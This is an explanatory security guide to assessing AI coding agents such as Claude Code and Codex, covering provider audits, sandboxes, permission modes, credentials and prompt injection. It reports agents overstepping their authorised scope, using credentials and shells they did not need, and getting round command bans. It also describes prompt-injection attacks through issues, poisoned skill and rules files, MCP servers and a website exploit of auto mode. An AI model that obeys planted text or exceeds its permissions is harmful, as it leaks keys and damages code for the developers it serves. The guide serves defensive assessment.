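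ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to identify its security risks and choose controls for them. A certification body audits the system and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. ISO 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to AI. A company certified under it has a managed process for assessing the effects of its AI systems, assigning responsibility for them and correcting problems. The standard doesn't set a minimum score for models on any test.

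These audits therefore reveal little about issue 123. The agent could read the planted instructions and send the cloud key to a stranger even if the provider closed old accounts on time, encrypted its disks, reviewed changes to its servers and met every other control in the SOC 2 report. The auditor examined how the company runs its service and didn't attack the agent. Anthropic lists its safeguards against prompt injection but warns that no system is completely immune. The certificates are better evidence on whether an outsider could steal stored prompts from the provider.

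The SOC 2 report is more useful than the ISO certificates because it describes individual tests and their failures. An assessor should first check whether the report covers the coding agent and any cloud environment the agent uses, since a report on an older chat product may not. The report also states the audit period, the exceptions the auditor found, and the controls that customers have to operate themselves. If it leaves out the cloud host, the customer needs the host's report too. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* mentions a security team on call around the clock, which is reassuring but, unlike the auditor's test results, is OpenAI's own description.

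### The provider as a source of software

The harness runs with the developer's permissions and downloads updates from the maker's servers. The maker, or an intruder who has taken over its release process, can therefore use an update to run code on every developer's machine. The contract can't prevent a bad update, though it can assign liability for one.

Updates also change the conditions on which the company approved the tool. A release of Claude Code introduced the metrics default mentioned above. After another change, interactive sessions usually started with the automated classifier in place of human prompts. A company that approved Claude Code on the understanding that developers confirm each command would have lost that control without deciding to give it up. Administrators can turn off the automatic mode through central settings, and they should explicitly set every option that the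 approval depends on, even when the current default is already the value they want.

The company can also keep developers on one version and test each new one on a spare machine before releasing it to them. But security fixes arrive the same way, so a two-week delay leaves developers exposed to known flaws for two more weeks. A sensible rule is to delay ordinary releases and have a quick route for urgent fixes. Flaws in the harness on a developer's own computer belong in the machine assessment, but how quickly the supplier fixes and announces them is evidence about the supplier.

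The provider's past incidents are also useful evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to a flaw BeyondTrust found in the Codex cloud environment with stricter input checks and tighter limits on the GitHub tokens. It is mildly reassuring that outside researchers found the flaw and OpenAI fixed it, but a customer also needs to know whether OpenAI searched its records for earlier attacks that used it. Customers could not have fixed the flaw themselves, but one that had connected only its billing repository would have had less to lose than one that had connected all its GitHub repositories.

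Claude Code's source code was also exposed in March 2026, which is a reason to examine Anthropic's release process. Publishing a harness's source doesn't in itself reveal any customer's code, but attackers can search it for flaws. The assessor should ask Anthropic how the exposure happened, what it has changed since, and whether the same weakness could have let someone send altered software to customers.

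After any such incident, the customer has to find out whether it was affected, and the provider holds some of the records it needs. OpenAI's *Governance* describes an interface that exports detailed logs of Codex activity for audits and investigations. It is best for the customer to check that its plan includes such logs, and to set up the export, before the first incident.

### Whether the model stays within its authorised scope

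An agent can do harm without an attacker if the model goes beyond what its user authorised. An agent asked to fix the leap-day bug might find a production password in an old file and use it to "correct" past invoices. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from the model's provider. Providers publish it in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model and the results.

The provider has the model months before customers do, can run it thousands of times and can switch off its safeguards to measure their effect. But it also wants to sell the model, and it chooses which tests to run and publish.

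In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad result even when that delays a product. However, customers can't tell from a press report how the tests worked or how the models already on sale performed in them. OpenAI's documentation lists two other 6.1 models, Sol and Terra, as available through its API. The shared version number doesn't show whether they behave like Astra, so customers should ask for the results for the exact model they use.

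Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards. Anthropic published one system card for both, so a reader has to check which of them each result describes and whether the safeguards were on. The harness and permissions used in the test also matter, because a model that stays within scope with three tools and a clean folder may not do so with a developer's full login.

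A customer can run its own small test. It could place a fake production password where the agent is likely to find it, set up an alert for any attempt to use the password, and tell the agent to work only on the project's files. It would then give the agent ten typical tasks, run each one ten times, and count the runs in which the agent uses the password.

Even if this never happens in the 100 runs, the true rate *p* could plausibly be as high as about 3%. That is the rate at which 100 clean runs would have only a 5% chance, found by solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05. If the company's developers give the agent 10,000 similar tasks a year, a 3% rate would mean 300 incidents. The test can therefore reveal a model that oversteps often, but it can't show that overstepping is rare enough to ignore. The 3% figure also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real work.

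The result also applies only to the model the company tested. Claude Code accepts general names such as "best", which currently selects a model from Anthropic's Opus line, and the provider can later assign such a name to another model. The company should specify the exact model version where the product allows it, and record the version either way.

### Depending on one vendor

Vyskočil and colleagues treat vendor dependency as a separate risk from vendor trust, and recent changes in terms support this distinction. A company that had zero data retention with Anthropic in May 2026 had to choose in June between accepting 30 days' retention and doing without the newest models. Changing cloud hosts would not have helped, because the rule applied on all of them. Anthropic later relaxed the rule for eligible enterprise customers, but no customer could have counted on that in June. Providers can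 also discontinue services. OpenAI shut down its interface for generating videos on 24 September 2026, and the same could happen to a coding product.

The assessor should find out how much notice the contract guarantees before the provider changes the terms, raises the price or retires a model. The assessor should also ask what the team would do if the agent stopped working tomorrow. If the developers could return to fixing bugs by hand, the team would lose some productivity. The loss would be much larger if the agent had written most of the billing program and none of the developers understood the code.

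A second supplier reduces this risk if the company has already tried it. Codex works with any server that has a compatible interface, so a company can keep the harness and change the model. The team keeps its settings and habits, but the new model has to go through the same tests. A second supplier also gives one more company access to the source code. For a small team, a written plan to work without the agent for a few weeks may be better.

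### A specimen statement for this layer

For the billing program, the residual-risk statement for the provider layer might read as follows. The company and its ratings are invented.

> The billing team uses Claude Code on company laptops through our Claude for Enterprise organisation. Anthropic has confirmed in writing that zero data retention is active. Developers may use only the Opus version named in the attached settings. Central settings restrict logins to our organisation and turn off metrics, error logs, surveys and the feedback command. Tests use invented customer records, and we try each new version of Claude Code on a spare machine before developers receive it. The first risk is **disclosure**. Anthropic still processes our source code and may keep a session for up to two years if its systems flag it. If an intruder or a court obtained that session, outsiders could read part of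 the billing program. We rate the likelihood as low and the impact as medium. The second risk is **software and model behaviour**. A harmful update could run with a developer's permissions, or the model could act outside its task, and either could damage whatever the laptop can reach. We rate the likelihood as low for the update and unknown for the model. Our 100 test runs found no case, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. The machine assessment covers the impact. The third risk is **losing the service**. If Anthropic withdrew the product or changed its terms, the team would fix bugs by hand, and we estimate that current work would be delayed by two weeks. We rate the likelihood as medium and the impact as low. Our only evidence that Anthropic deletes our prompts is the contract and its SOC 2 report, and we have not seen independent tests of whether this model stays within its authorised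 scope. The head of billing accepts the risks of disclosure and of losing the service, and will decide on the risk from software and model behaviour when the machine assessment is complete.

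## Assessing the machine the agent runs on

The provider assessment for the billing program did not settle how much damage a harmful update or a straying model could do, because that depends on what the agent can reach. The machine assessment therefore starts with an inventory of everything the agent's account can access. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls the access an agent inherits from its environment "ambient authority" and traces many agent risks to it.

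The table shows an inventory for an invented billing developer. The last column lists what the agent needs to fix the leap-day bug.

| Item | Open to the agent | Needed for the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | The developer's home folder, including four other projects | The billing project folder |
| Credentials | A cloud key, a GitHub login key and a package registry token | Permission to push to one branch |
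| Cloud roles | Reading and writing the live billing database | None |
| Repositories | Reading and changing 40 company repositories | One repository |
| Internal services | The staff wiki, the ticket system and two test servers | The text of issue 123 |
| Network destinations | Any address | The model provider, GitHub and the package registry |

Developers forget old keys, so the assessor should fill in the middle column from a session that has the agent's permissions. That means listing the environment variables (named values that programs in the session can read), searching for credential files, and querying the cloud service to find out what each key allows.

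The assessor works out the blast radius from the inventory by following each credential to whatever it opens, adding that to the list, and repeating until the list stops growing. For example, the GitHub key lets the agent change the billing repository, which contains a build script. The build pipeline runs that script with a deployment key that opens the live billing server. The live server is therefore within the blast radius even after the company removes the cloud key from the laptop. Goel describes pipelines as privilege amplification because they often have wider access than the agent that triggers them.

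For the severity half of his calculation, Clinton asks whether the result would be an anomaly, an annoyance, a data exposure or a true incident. If the agent deleted the project folder, it would annoy one developer for an hour. If it copied the billing database, it would expose every customer's data. The assessor should judge severity by what the access permits rather than by what current models tend to do, because a model upgrade can change an agent's behaviour. After one upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent to write a fix for the first time, although its tools, permissions and prompts were unchanged.

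Goel also ran a small experiment on how readily an agent uses access it doesn't need. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without mitigations and ten times with them. Without mitigations, the agent exposed secrets held in environment variables in all ten runs of one scenario. In another, it used the shell in four runs, although it only needed to read and write files. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. Goel designed the scenarios to illustrate the risks, and the model is now old, so the results don't predict how often this happens at work. They are still a good reason to remove a credential instead of trusting the agent to ignore it.

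### Permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions run without human approval, but it doesn't limit what a command can access once it is running. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper from the security company NCC Group, lists six modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual (listed as *default*) | Reading | Sensitive work |
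| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | Code the developer is reviewing |
| Plan | Reading | Exploring a project before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, with background safety checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only tools approved in advance | Pipelines and scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

Some of these modes allow more than their names suggest. According to Anthropic, accept-edits mode also lets the agent delete files in the project folder. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before its file tools read or write outside that folder, but an approved shell command can still write anywhere the developer's account can.

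Administrators can add rules that deny, allow or require approval for particular actions. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, so they always override the others. But a rule against a command matches only the command as written. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on `git` by calling it from a Python script. Deny rules are therefore better at preventing accidents than at stopping an agent that is looking for another way to run the command.

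The low refusal rate in Anthropic's study of testers suggests that approval fatigue weakens manual mode too. An assessor should therefore rate a mode by what it lets through when nobody reads the approval prompts. The classifier in auto mode isn't subject to this fatigue, but Anthropic describes it as a control on each action, not an isolation boundary. Anthropic adds that a boundary still gives extra protection when the agent runs unattended.

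### Six places to run the agent

The places an agent can run differ mainly in what enforces the limits and what they leave open.

| Setting | What enforces the limit | What stays reachable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop without a sandbox | The developer's account permissions | Everything in the inventory |
| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system and a network proxy | Most files, for reading; anything open to tools outside the sandbox |
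| Container | The container software and the host's kernel | Shared folders, credentials inside the container and permitted addresses |
| Virtual machine | Virtualization software and a separate kernel | Shared folders, credentials inside the machine and permitted addresses |
| Vendor-hosted session | The vendor's virtual machine and proxies | The connected repository and permitted addresses |
| Build pipeline | The build server's configuration | Any secrets the pipeline gives to the job |

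**A laptop without a sandbox** is a common case because Claude Code on the command line runs without one by default. Plaskett found that the Cursor editor turns on its sandbox by default on macOS. The graphical and command-line versions of a product can have different controls, so the assessor has to examine each version that developers use.

**An operating-system sandbox** restricts the commands the agent runs on the same computer. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that, by default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder but can read almost the whole computer, including the usual locations of cloud and login keys. No network address is approved in advance, so Claude Code asks for approval the first time a command needs a new one. If the instructions in issue 123 made the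 agent read the cloud key, that request might be the only thing keeping the key from the attacker.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and, according to Anthropic, any programs those commands start. File tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points) still run directly on the computer. The sandbox's approval setting is also separate from the session's approval mode, and the two are easy to confuse. With the sandbox set to "auto-allow", a sandboxed command can change project files without asking, even if the session is in manual mode.

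The sandbox can also be missing without the developer noticing. If it can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Claude Code has no built-in sandbox on native Windows, so developers there need a container or WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to run it again outside.

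Administrators can close most of these gaps through central settings. They can prevent Claude Code from starting without its sandbox or retrying commands outside it, block reads of credential folders, and lock the list of approved addresses. But developers can still exempt more commands from the sandbox, and Anthropic offers no central setting to stop them. The assessor should record this as part of the residual risk.

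Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime, still in beta, which applies the same kind of limits to the whole Claude Code process. If its settings file is missing, the runtime starts with strict built-in limits, so a company can't assume its settings loaded just because the runtime started. The session also needs to write to some of Claude Code's configuration folders. Unless the company blocks writes to the sensitive parts of those folders, a compromised session could leave a hook that runs without a sandbox the next time the developer starts the agent.

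**A container** gives the agent its own set of files but shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The whole harness runs inside the container, including its file tools and any MCP servers it starts. A container protects little if it can access the developer's entire home folder, so the assessor should check which folders it can write to, which credentials it holds and which network addresses it can reach. Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks addresses by default. Adding this example to a repository doesn't force developers to use it, so the company needs device management or a list of permitted software to stop them from running the agent elsewhere.

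**A virtual machine** is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and Anthropic considers a dedicated one the strongest separation. It protects the laptop well, but it doesn't protect the billing database if a developer copies the cloud key into the virtual machine.

**A vendor-hosted session** runs on a machine the company doesn't control, so the vendor is responsible for fixing flaws there, such as the one in Codex's cloud environment. The company still controls what the session can do to its repositories. Anthropic's proxy stops the session from deleting branches, but the branches it can update depend on the GitHub access the developer connected. If the developer can bypass the protection on the main branch, the session can too. The assessor should also check that a session is really remote. Claude Code's Remote Control feature shows a session in the browser, but the agent runs on the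 developer's computer, without a cloud virtual machine or sandbox.

**A build pipeline** often holds deployment keys, and nobody is present to answer permission prompts. Any agent in it should run as a separate job without those keys, on code that a colleague has already reviewed. Even an agent that only triggers the pipeline may be able to read secrets in the pipeline's logs.

### Egress control and credentials

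In most of these settings, the company can also restrict where data goes and keep valuable credentials out of the agent's environment. Clinton calls an allowlist of destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic passes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure and that forwards requests only to approved addresses. He argues that a compromised agent then cannot send anything to an address the attacker controls.

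That is true only if outsiders can't receive data at the approved addresses. Plaskett found that Cursor's default list of trusted hosts includes GitHub and Google's cloud platform, where users can publish their own content, so an attacker could use them to send and receive data. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the hostname but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish the company's account on a site from an attacker's. The company could give the agent a tool that reads only the billing repository and its issues, and block all other access to GitHub. It could also supply its own proxy that inspects the traffic.

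Clinton's rule for credentials is that the agent's environment "should never hold a credential worth stealing". In Claude Cowork's remote sessions, Anthropic applies this rule to the connectors that link the agent to other services:

1. The agent calls the connector without the real token.
2. A proxy outside the environment adds the token and forwards the request.
3. The agent receives the service's response but not the token.

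The agent can't leak a token it never holds, but it can use whatever access the proxy provides during the session. If the proxy added the cloud key to every database request, planted instructions could still make the agent read customers' records, so the token also needs narrow permissions. For the leap-day fix, it should allow the agent to read one repository and push to one branch. Goel warns that managing such tokens takes extra infrastructure and can complicate work.

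### Terok as a worked example

Terok, the open-source tool by Vyskočil and colleagues, combines these controls so that the agent can work without approval at each step. Its design treats the model, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted. It trusts the host computer, the container software and the safeguards that run outside the container. The developers first expected a container to be enough, then added three more safeguards as they found further risks. With Terok, the leap-day fix would go roughly like this:

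1. Terok creates a container for the task and a separate copy of the billing repository, called the git gateway.
2. The agent works freely in the container. It can install packages and run any command there.
3. A firewall checks each outgoing connection. If an address isn't on the list, the developer receives a notification and allows or refuses the connection.
4. When the agent contacts the model, a credential vault outside the container inserts the real access key.
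5. The agent pushes its fix to the gateway, and the developer reviews it before forwarding it to the real repository.

The vault is necessary because an agent can't contact the model without a key. Vyskočil and colleagues point to a March 2026 attempt to steal such keys by attacking LiteLLM, a software package for calling language models. Under this design, the agent might still obey the instructions in issue 123, but it would find no cloud key in the container.

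The design still depends on people in two places. The firewall's notifications are approval prompts, so developers may get tired of them too. Review before forwarding also takes effort, and a hidden backdoor is hard to spot, according to the paper. The gateway carries code but not yet issues or pull requests, so the text of issue 123 would have to reach the agent by another route, perhaps through the developer pasting it in.

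Vyskočil and colleagues do not claim that Terok protects against escape from the container or a compromised host. A micro-VM, a lightweight virtual machine, would isolate the agent more strongly, but Terok's version is experimental. The paper explains which risks each safeguard addresses but reports no test attacks on Terok, so a company should test its own installation before relying on it.

### What vendors count as a vulnerability

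When a limit on a coding agent fails, the company needs to know whether the vendor will treat the failure as a bug. It is hard to say which failures are bugs because coding agents are meant to run commands. Plaskett's white paper tries to answer this question for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as they worked in May 2026. *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on the white paper in July.

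Much depends on workspace trust, the prompt in which a developer confirms that a folder is safe to work in. If code from the folder runs before the developer accepts, that is a vulnerability. Once the developer has accepted, a harmful command isn't necessarily a flaw in the product. Plaskett found that vendors had still fixed several kinds of failure that occur after acceptance:

- A command gets out of the sandbox.
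- An action avoids a prompt that should have appeared.
- The agent overwrites a protected file, such as its own settings.
- The agent connects to an address it shouldn't be able to reach.

Vendors treat other outcomes as the user's risk. If a developer trusts a folder whose settings launch a malicious script, or chooses a mode that skips permission checks, vendors consider the product to be working as intended. In general, the user is responsible for the environment the agent runs in, while the vendor is responsible for protecting files outside the project and making the sandbox and network controls work. Cursor's editor doesn't show the trust prompt by default, so opening a folder there in effect trusts it. A company that relies on the prompt has to turn it on.

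The white paper lists six fixed sandbox escapes across the three products. In several of them, a sandboxed command left something in the project that a program outside the sandbox later acted on. It also lists ten cases in which an agent avoided a permission prompt, nine of them in Claude Code. Most happened because the harness misclassified a command, often as read-only. All five listed cases in which an agent could overwrite protected files were in Cursor.

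A higher count doesn't necessarily mean a product is less secure, because its vendor may have looked harder for flaws or published more of them. Plaskett also found that a flaw in one agent often appeared in another with a similar design. So when a vendor announces a fix, a company that uses a competing agent should ask its own vendor about the same problem.

The study focuses on attacks that run code and covers data theft in less depth. It also excludes MCP servers, plugins and cloud agents, so it can't show whether the cloud key is safe. Its results are still a clear reason not to rely on the model's own judgement. In limited testing, models often refused commands that looked malicious but ran harmful ones that looked like part of a normal build.

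### When the vendor won't fix it

Sergey (2026), in *TrustFall*, describes a case on the user's side of this line. Rony Utevsky of Adversa AI tested the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot. In all four, a repository could define an MCP server that started as soon as the developer accepted the trust prompt, and "yes" was the default answer. The server runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access, so it can read the cloud key before the model has done anything.

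Gemini's trust prompt lists the MCP servers that are about to start, while Cursor's only mentions MCP. The prompts in Claude Code and Copilot do neither. Earlier versions of Claude Code warned about MCP servers and let the developer continue without them. In a build pipeline, Claude Code shows no trust prompt, so an outsider's pull request could start a program there without anyone's approval.

Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. According to Adversa, Anthropic replied that a developer who accepts the prompt consents to the project's whole configuration, so anything that runs afterwards is by design. Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but objects that the developer's consent isn't informed. It also points out that if a repository tries to turn off permission checks, Claude Code shows a red warning with "no" as the default. Anthropic answers that the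 two settings work on different surfaces.

Anthropic's position is consistent with the line Plaskett describes. But Adversa is right that few developers who are asked whether they trust a folder would guess that a program is about to start with access to their other projects. Anthropic's argument is weakest for pipelines, where nobody sees the prompt, unless setting up the pipeline counts as consent to everything later pull requests contain. According to Anthropic's current documentation, MCP servers defined by a project have their own approval prompt, which does not appear in some sessions. Adversa tested version 2.1.129, so an assessor should check the version the company has installed.

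When a vendor won't change a behaviour, the assessor should treat it as a permanent feature of the product. A scanner for known vulnerabilities will probably never report it, so the company has to find its own control, test it and rate the risk that remains. For this case, Adversa recommends central settings that a repository can't override. They turn off automatic approval of MCP servers and list the ones the company permits. Developers can also use a disposable container whenever they open an unfamiliar repository. In the pipeline, the company can keep the agent away from outsiders' pull requests and from production secrets.

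The risk rating depends on how the agent is used. Only staff can change the billing repository, so an outsider would first have to get a malicious change past them. A developer who checks out strangers' code every day is directly exposed to malicious code. If the company can't enforce a control for that developer, the risk owner should reject that use. The assessment should include the vendor's reply, its date and the product version, so that a later reader can tell whether the reply or the version has changed.

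### Testing that the limits hold

A settings file shows only the intended limits, so the assessor should also try to break each one. The tests below use fake keys and harmless files.

| Limit | Test | Result if the limit holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing files | Try to create an empty file outside the permitted folders. | The operating system refuses. |
| Reading credentials | Put a fake key in the usual folder, then try to read it with a shell command, the agent's file tool and each MCP server. | Every attempt fails. |
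| Network | Contact a test server that the company owns and that isn't on the allowlist. | The server receives nothing. |
| Failed sandbox | On a spare machine, remove a component the sandbox needs and start the agent. | The agent refuses to start. |
| Central settings | As an ordinary developer, try to add an approved address. | The new address stays blocked. |
| Repository settings | Open a test project whose MCP server only creates a marker file. | No marker file appears. |
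| Protected branches | Push a harmless change to the main branch of a test repository with the same rules. | GitHub rejects it. |

Anthropic suggests a version of the first test in its documentation. The company assessing the agent should run the tests in every setting where developers use it, including the pipeline. Some results are predictable. For example, Claude Code's built-in sandbox may stop shell commands from reading the fake key while an MCP server can still read it.

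The assessor should repeat each test with the limit switched off. If the test server still receives nothing, it may be down, and the first result is not evidence that the limit works. It is also better to run the test command directly inside the sandbox than to ask the model to run it, because the model may refuse, which would leave the sandbox untested. Plaskett warns that models sometimes list tools that don't exist, so the assessor should not ask the model which tools it has.

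Passing all seven tests shows that the settings are active and block ordinary attempts. A skilled attacker might still find a way out, and the combined assessment has to allow for that.

### A specimen statement for the machine

For the billing program, the residual-risk statement for the machine layer might read as follows. The company, its ratings and its test results are again invented.

> The billing team runs Claude Code in a container on company laptops, and device management prevents it from starting anywhere else. The container holds the billing repository, invented customer records and the agent's login to Anthropic. We have removed the cloud key from the laptops. A proxy outside the container adds a GitHub token that can read the billing repository and its issues and push to any branch except the main one. The firewall allows connections only to Anthropic, our package registry and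 this proxy. A colleague must approve every change to a build script before the pipeline runs it. We tested the current version with seven attempts to get past these limits. All seven were blocked, and the same attempts succeeded when we switched the limits off. The first risk, which we rate as medium impact, is **theft of source code**. The agent could send the billing code to an outsider through an approved address, since outsiders can also open accounts with Anthropic. The second risk, also medium impact, is **damage to the code**. The agent could delete its branch, which we can restore, or add a subtle flaw that our reviewers miss. The third risk is **escape from the container**. The container shares the laptop's kernel, and the laptop still holds the developer's email and GitHub logins, so an escape could expose 40 repositories. We rate the impact as high and have no figures for the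 likelihood. The provider assessment left open the risk from a harmful update or a model that acts outside its task. Inside the container, neither could reach the billing database directly, so we rate the impact as medium, and the head of billing accepts that risk. The head of billing will decide on the other three risks after the prompt assessment, which covers how likely planted text is to trigger them.

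## Assessing what the agent reads

The head of billing still has to decide on three risks from the machine assessment: theft of source code, damage to the code, and escape from the container. How likely they are depends largely on whether an outsider's text can steer the agent.

### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

Database programmers dealt with a similar problem long ago. If a program pastes a customer's name into a database command, a customer who types part of a command into the name field can make the database run it. The usual fix is to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as part of the command.

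A language model computes its reply from a single sequence of tokens that includes both the developer's request and the text of issue 123, with no separate channel for data. Role labels make the model less likely to follow instructions that appear in the data, but they don't prevent it from doing so, as the database's separate channel does.

The agent's job makes the line even harder to draw. A developer who types "fix issue 123" is asking the agent to act on a stranger's text. If the customer writes that an invoice for 29 February should charge for one full day, the agent should do what the customer asks. If the customer asks for a copy of the program's settings, the agent should refuse, even if both requests are in the same issue and concern the same bug. The model has to judge what the developer would want. A filter that removed every request from the issue would also remove the bug report.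 The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Who can write each source of text

The inventory below sorts the billing agent's possible sources by who can write to them, starting with the most trusted.

| Who can write it | Text the agent reads |
| --- | --- |
| The provider and the maker of the harness | System message; descriptions of built-in tools |
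| The developer | The request; personal instruction files |
| Staff who can change the repository | Source code, tests and comments; the project's instruction file |
| Outside suppliers | Packages and their documentation; MCP servers' tool descriptions and results; skill files from marketplaces |
| Anyone | Issues and comments on an open repository; web pages; log entries that repeat what a customer typed |
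| The agent | Memory, meaning notes it saves for later sessions; summaries it passes to other agents |

The assessor should trace each text the agent reads back to the least trusted person who can influence it. If a colleague opens a ticket and pastes in a customer's email, for example, the customer wrote part of the ticket. The agent's memory needs particular care, because notes it takes while reading a hostile web page may carry the page's instructions into a session months later.

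The same type of file can also have different authors in different projects. Only staff can edit the billing project's instruction file, but strangers wrote the instruction files in any outside repository a developer clones. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes how agents treat such files as trusted configuration. It also describes an attack in which hidden text in a GitHub issue led an agent to cross the boundary between repositories. The agent used an MCP server whose token gave blanket access to every repository it covered, and the agent's settings allowed the reading without a confirmation prompt. With the billing developer's original key, such an attack could have reached 40 repositories.

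Skill files contain instructions for a type of task and sometimes scripts. For *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with Transurban, a toll-road company. They report that developers there, as elsewhere, find skills in public marketplaces, open-source repositories and colleagues' projects, and that the files rarely go through code review or dependency scanning.

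A study by Liu and colleagues of 98,380 skills from community registries confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. A skill picked at random is therefore unlikely to be malicious, but developers don't pick at random, and attackers imitate well-known names to attract downloads. Another investigation found critical security flaws, a broader category, in 13.4% of the public skills in one registry.

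The assessor can check the inventory by recording the full input of several typical sessions and tracing each piece of text to its author. The assessor will probably find text that no developer mentioned, because the agent opened it without being asked.

### Measurements with poisoned instruction files

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) introduced AIShellJack, a framework that tests whether a poisoned rules file can make a coding agent run harmful commands on the developer's machine. The commands come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of test attacks. The full set has 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods.

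*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a later article by the same team, summarises the results. In each test, the assistant received an ordinary coding task and the framework recorded the commands it executed. The team tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five codebases, using several models, and found attack success rates from 41% to 84%. The article concludes that the cause is a fundamental flaw in the assistants' architecture. Similar results across both products and several models support that view, but the rates are a poor guide to current versions because the tests used software from 2025.

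Yang and colleagues drew on the same library for a larger study. They selected 471 harmful Linux commands and had six language models write a harmless-sounding description of each, which gave 2,826 skill files. They tested these on Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, the agents available at Transurban. In every run, the agent had 120 seconds to build the same small web application and could act without approval. Across 5,629 completed runs, the attacks succeeded about 96% of the time with Gemini CLI and 72–74% with Qwen Code.

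Yang and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent said it would run the harmful command or confirmed that it had. According to a separate check of the command logs, the command executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. The researchers attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which they say usually stopped the agents before the command could finish. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many agents would have changed course after a closer look at the command. The study measures willingness to comply, so the 96% figure is not a rate of actual damage.

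The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than it looks. Three small language models judged each transcript, and the majority verdict was used. On Qwen Code's transcripts, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict. One judge alone would have put the rate at 22% and another at 95%, because Qwen Code often mentioned the harmful step and then started on the web application without clearly committing to that step. One author then labelled 220 disputed transcripts from the two agents without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the majority on about 94% of them. The resulting estimate for Qwen Code is 71%, with a plausible range of 66% to 76%.

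Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because more elaborate attacks might succeed more often. But the test conditions also made the attacks more likely to succeed, since the agents had automatic approval and their instructions were to review the available skills before starting. A company that blocks unreviewed skills would see far fewer successful attacks of this kind.

In the study, the agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 2% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the harmful step or not got round to it, so a company can't rely on the agent to warn it. Attack success rates also varied with the attacker's goal. For commands that send data out, the attack succeeded in 95.5% of Gemini CLI's runs but only 38.5% of Qwen Code's. An assessor worried about a stolen key should use those figures instead of the overall ones.

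A better model may not solve this problem. An agent is supposed to follow its skill files, so it is behaving normally when it follows a bad one. The company made the mistake earlier, when it let the file in.

### Zero per cent and 80 per cent

Anthropic reports much lower attack success rates for text that an agent reads while working. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 11 scenarios. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded. The model ran in Claude Cowork, so the auto mode result doesn't directly apply to Claude Code.

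For a separate test of Claude Code, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of Codex. For a company choosing between the two products, the comparison is more informative than Opus 5's result alone, although Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI has since released a new version of the Codex mode.

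On 26 August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, challenged this result in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026). He asked Claude Code to summarise a website he had prepared, and in 60% to 80% of runs his code ran on the computer. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger acknowledges that the samples are small. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 95%.

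Both results can be right because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured how many attacks from a prepared set worked on a model the attacks weren't made for. Rehberger designed an attack for this particular product and measured how reliably it worked. One working attack is enough to show that auto mode can fail, but his percentage is not the chance that a random hostile website will take over the agent. Trajectory Labs' zero likewise doesn't measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed.

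Anthropic warns in its system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and it describes the attackers in its browser and coding tests as adaptive, meaning that they refine their attacks by interacting with the model. In the coding test, though, an automated attacker practised on earlier models and then used what it had learned against Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't specify which model the red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to test it) practised on for the browser test.

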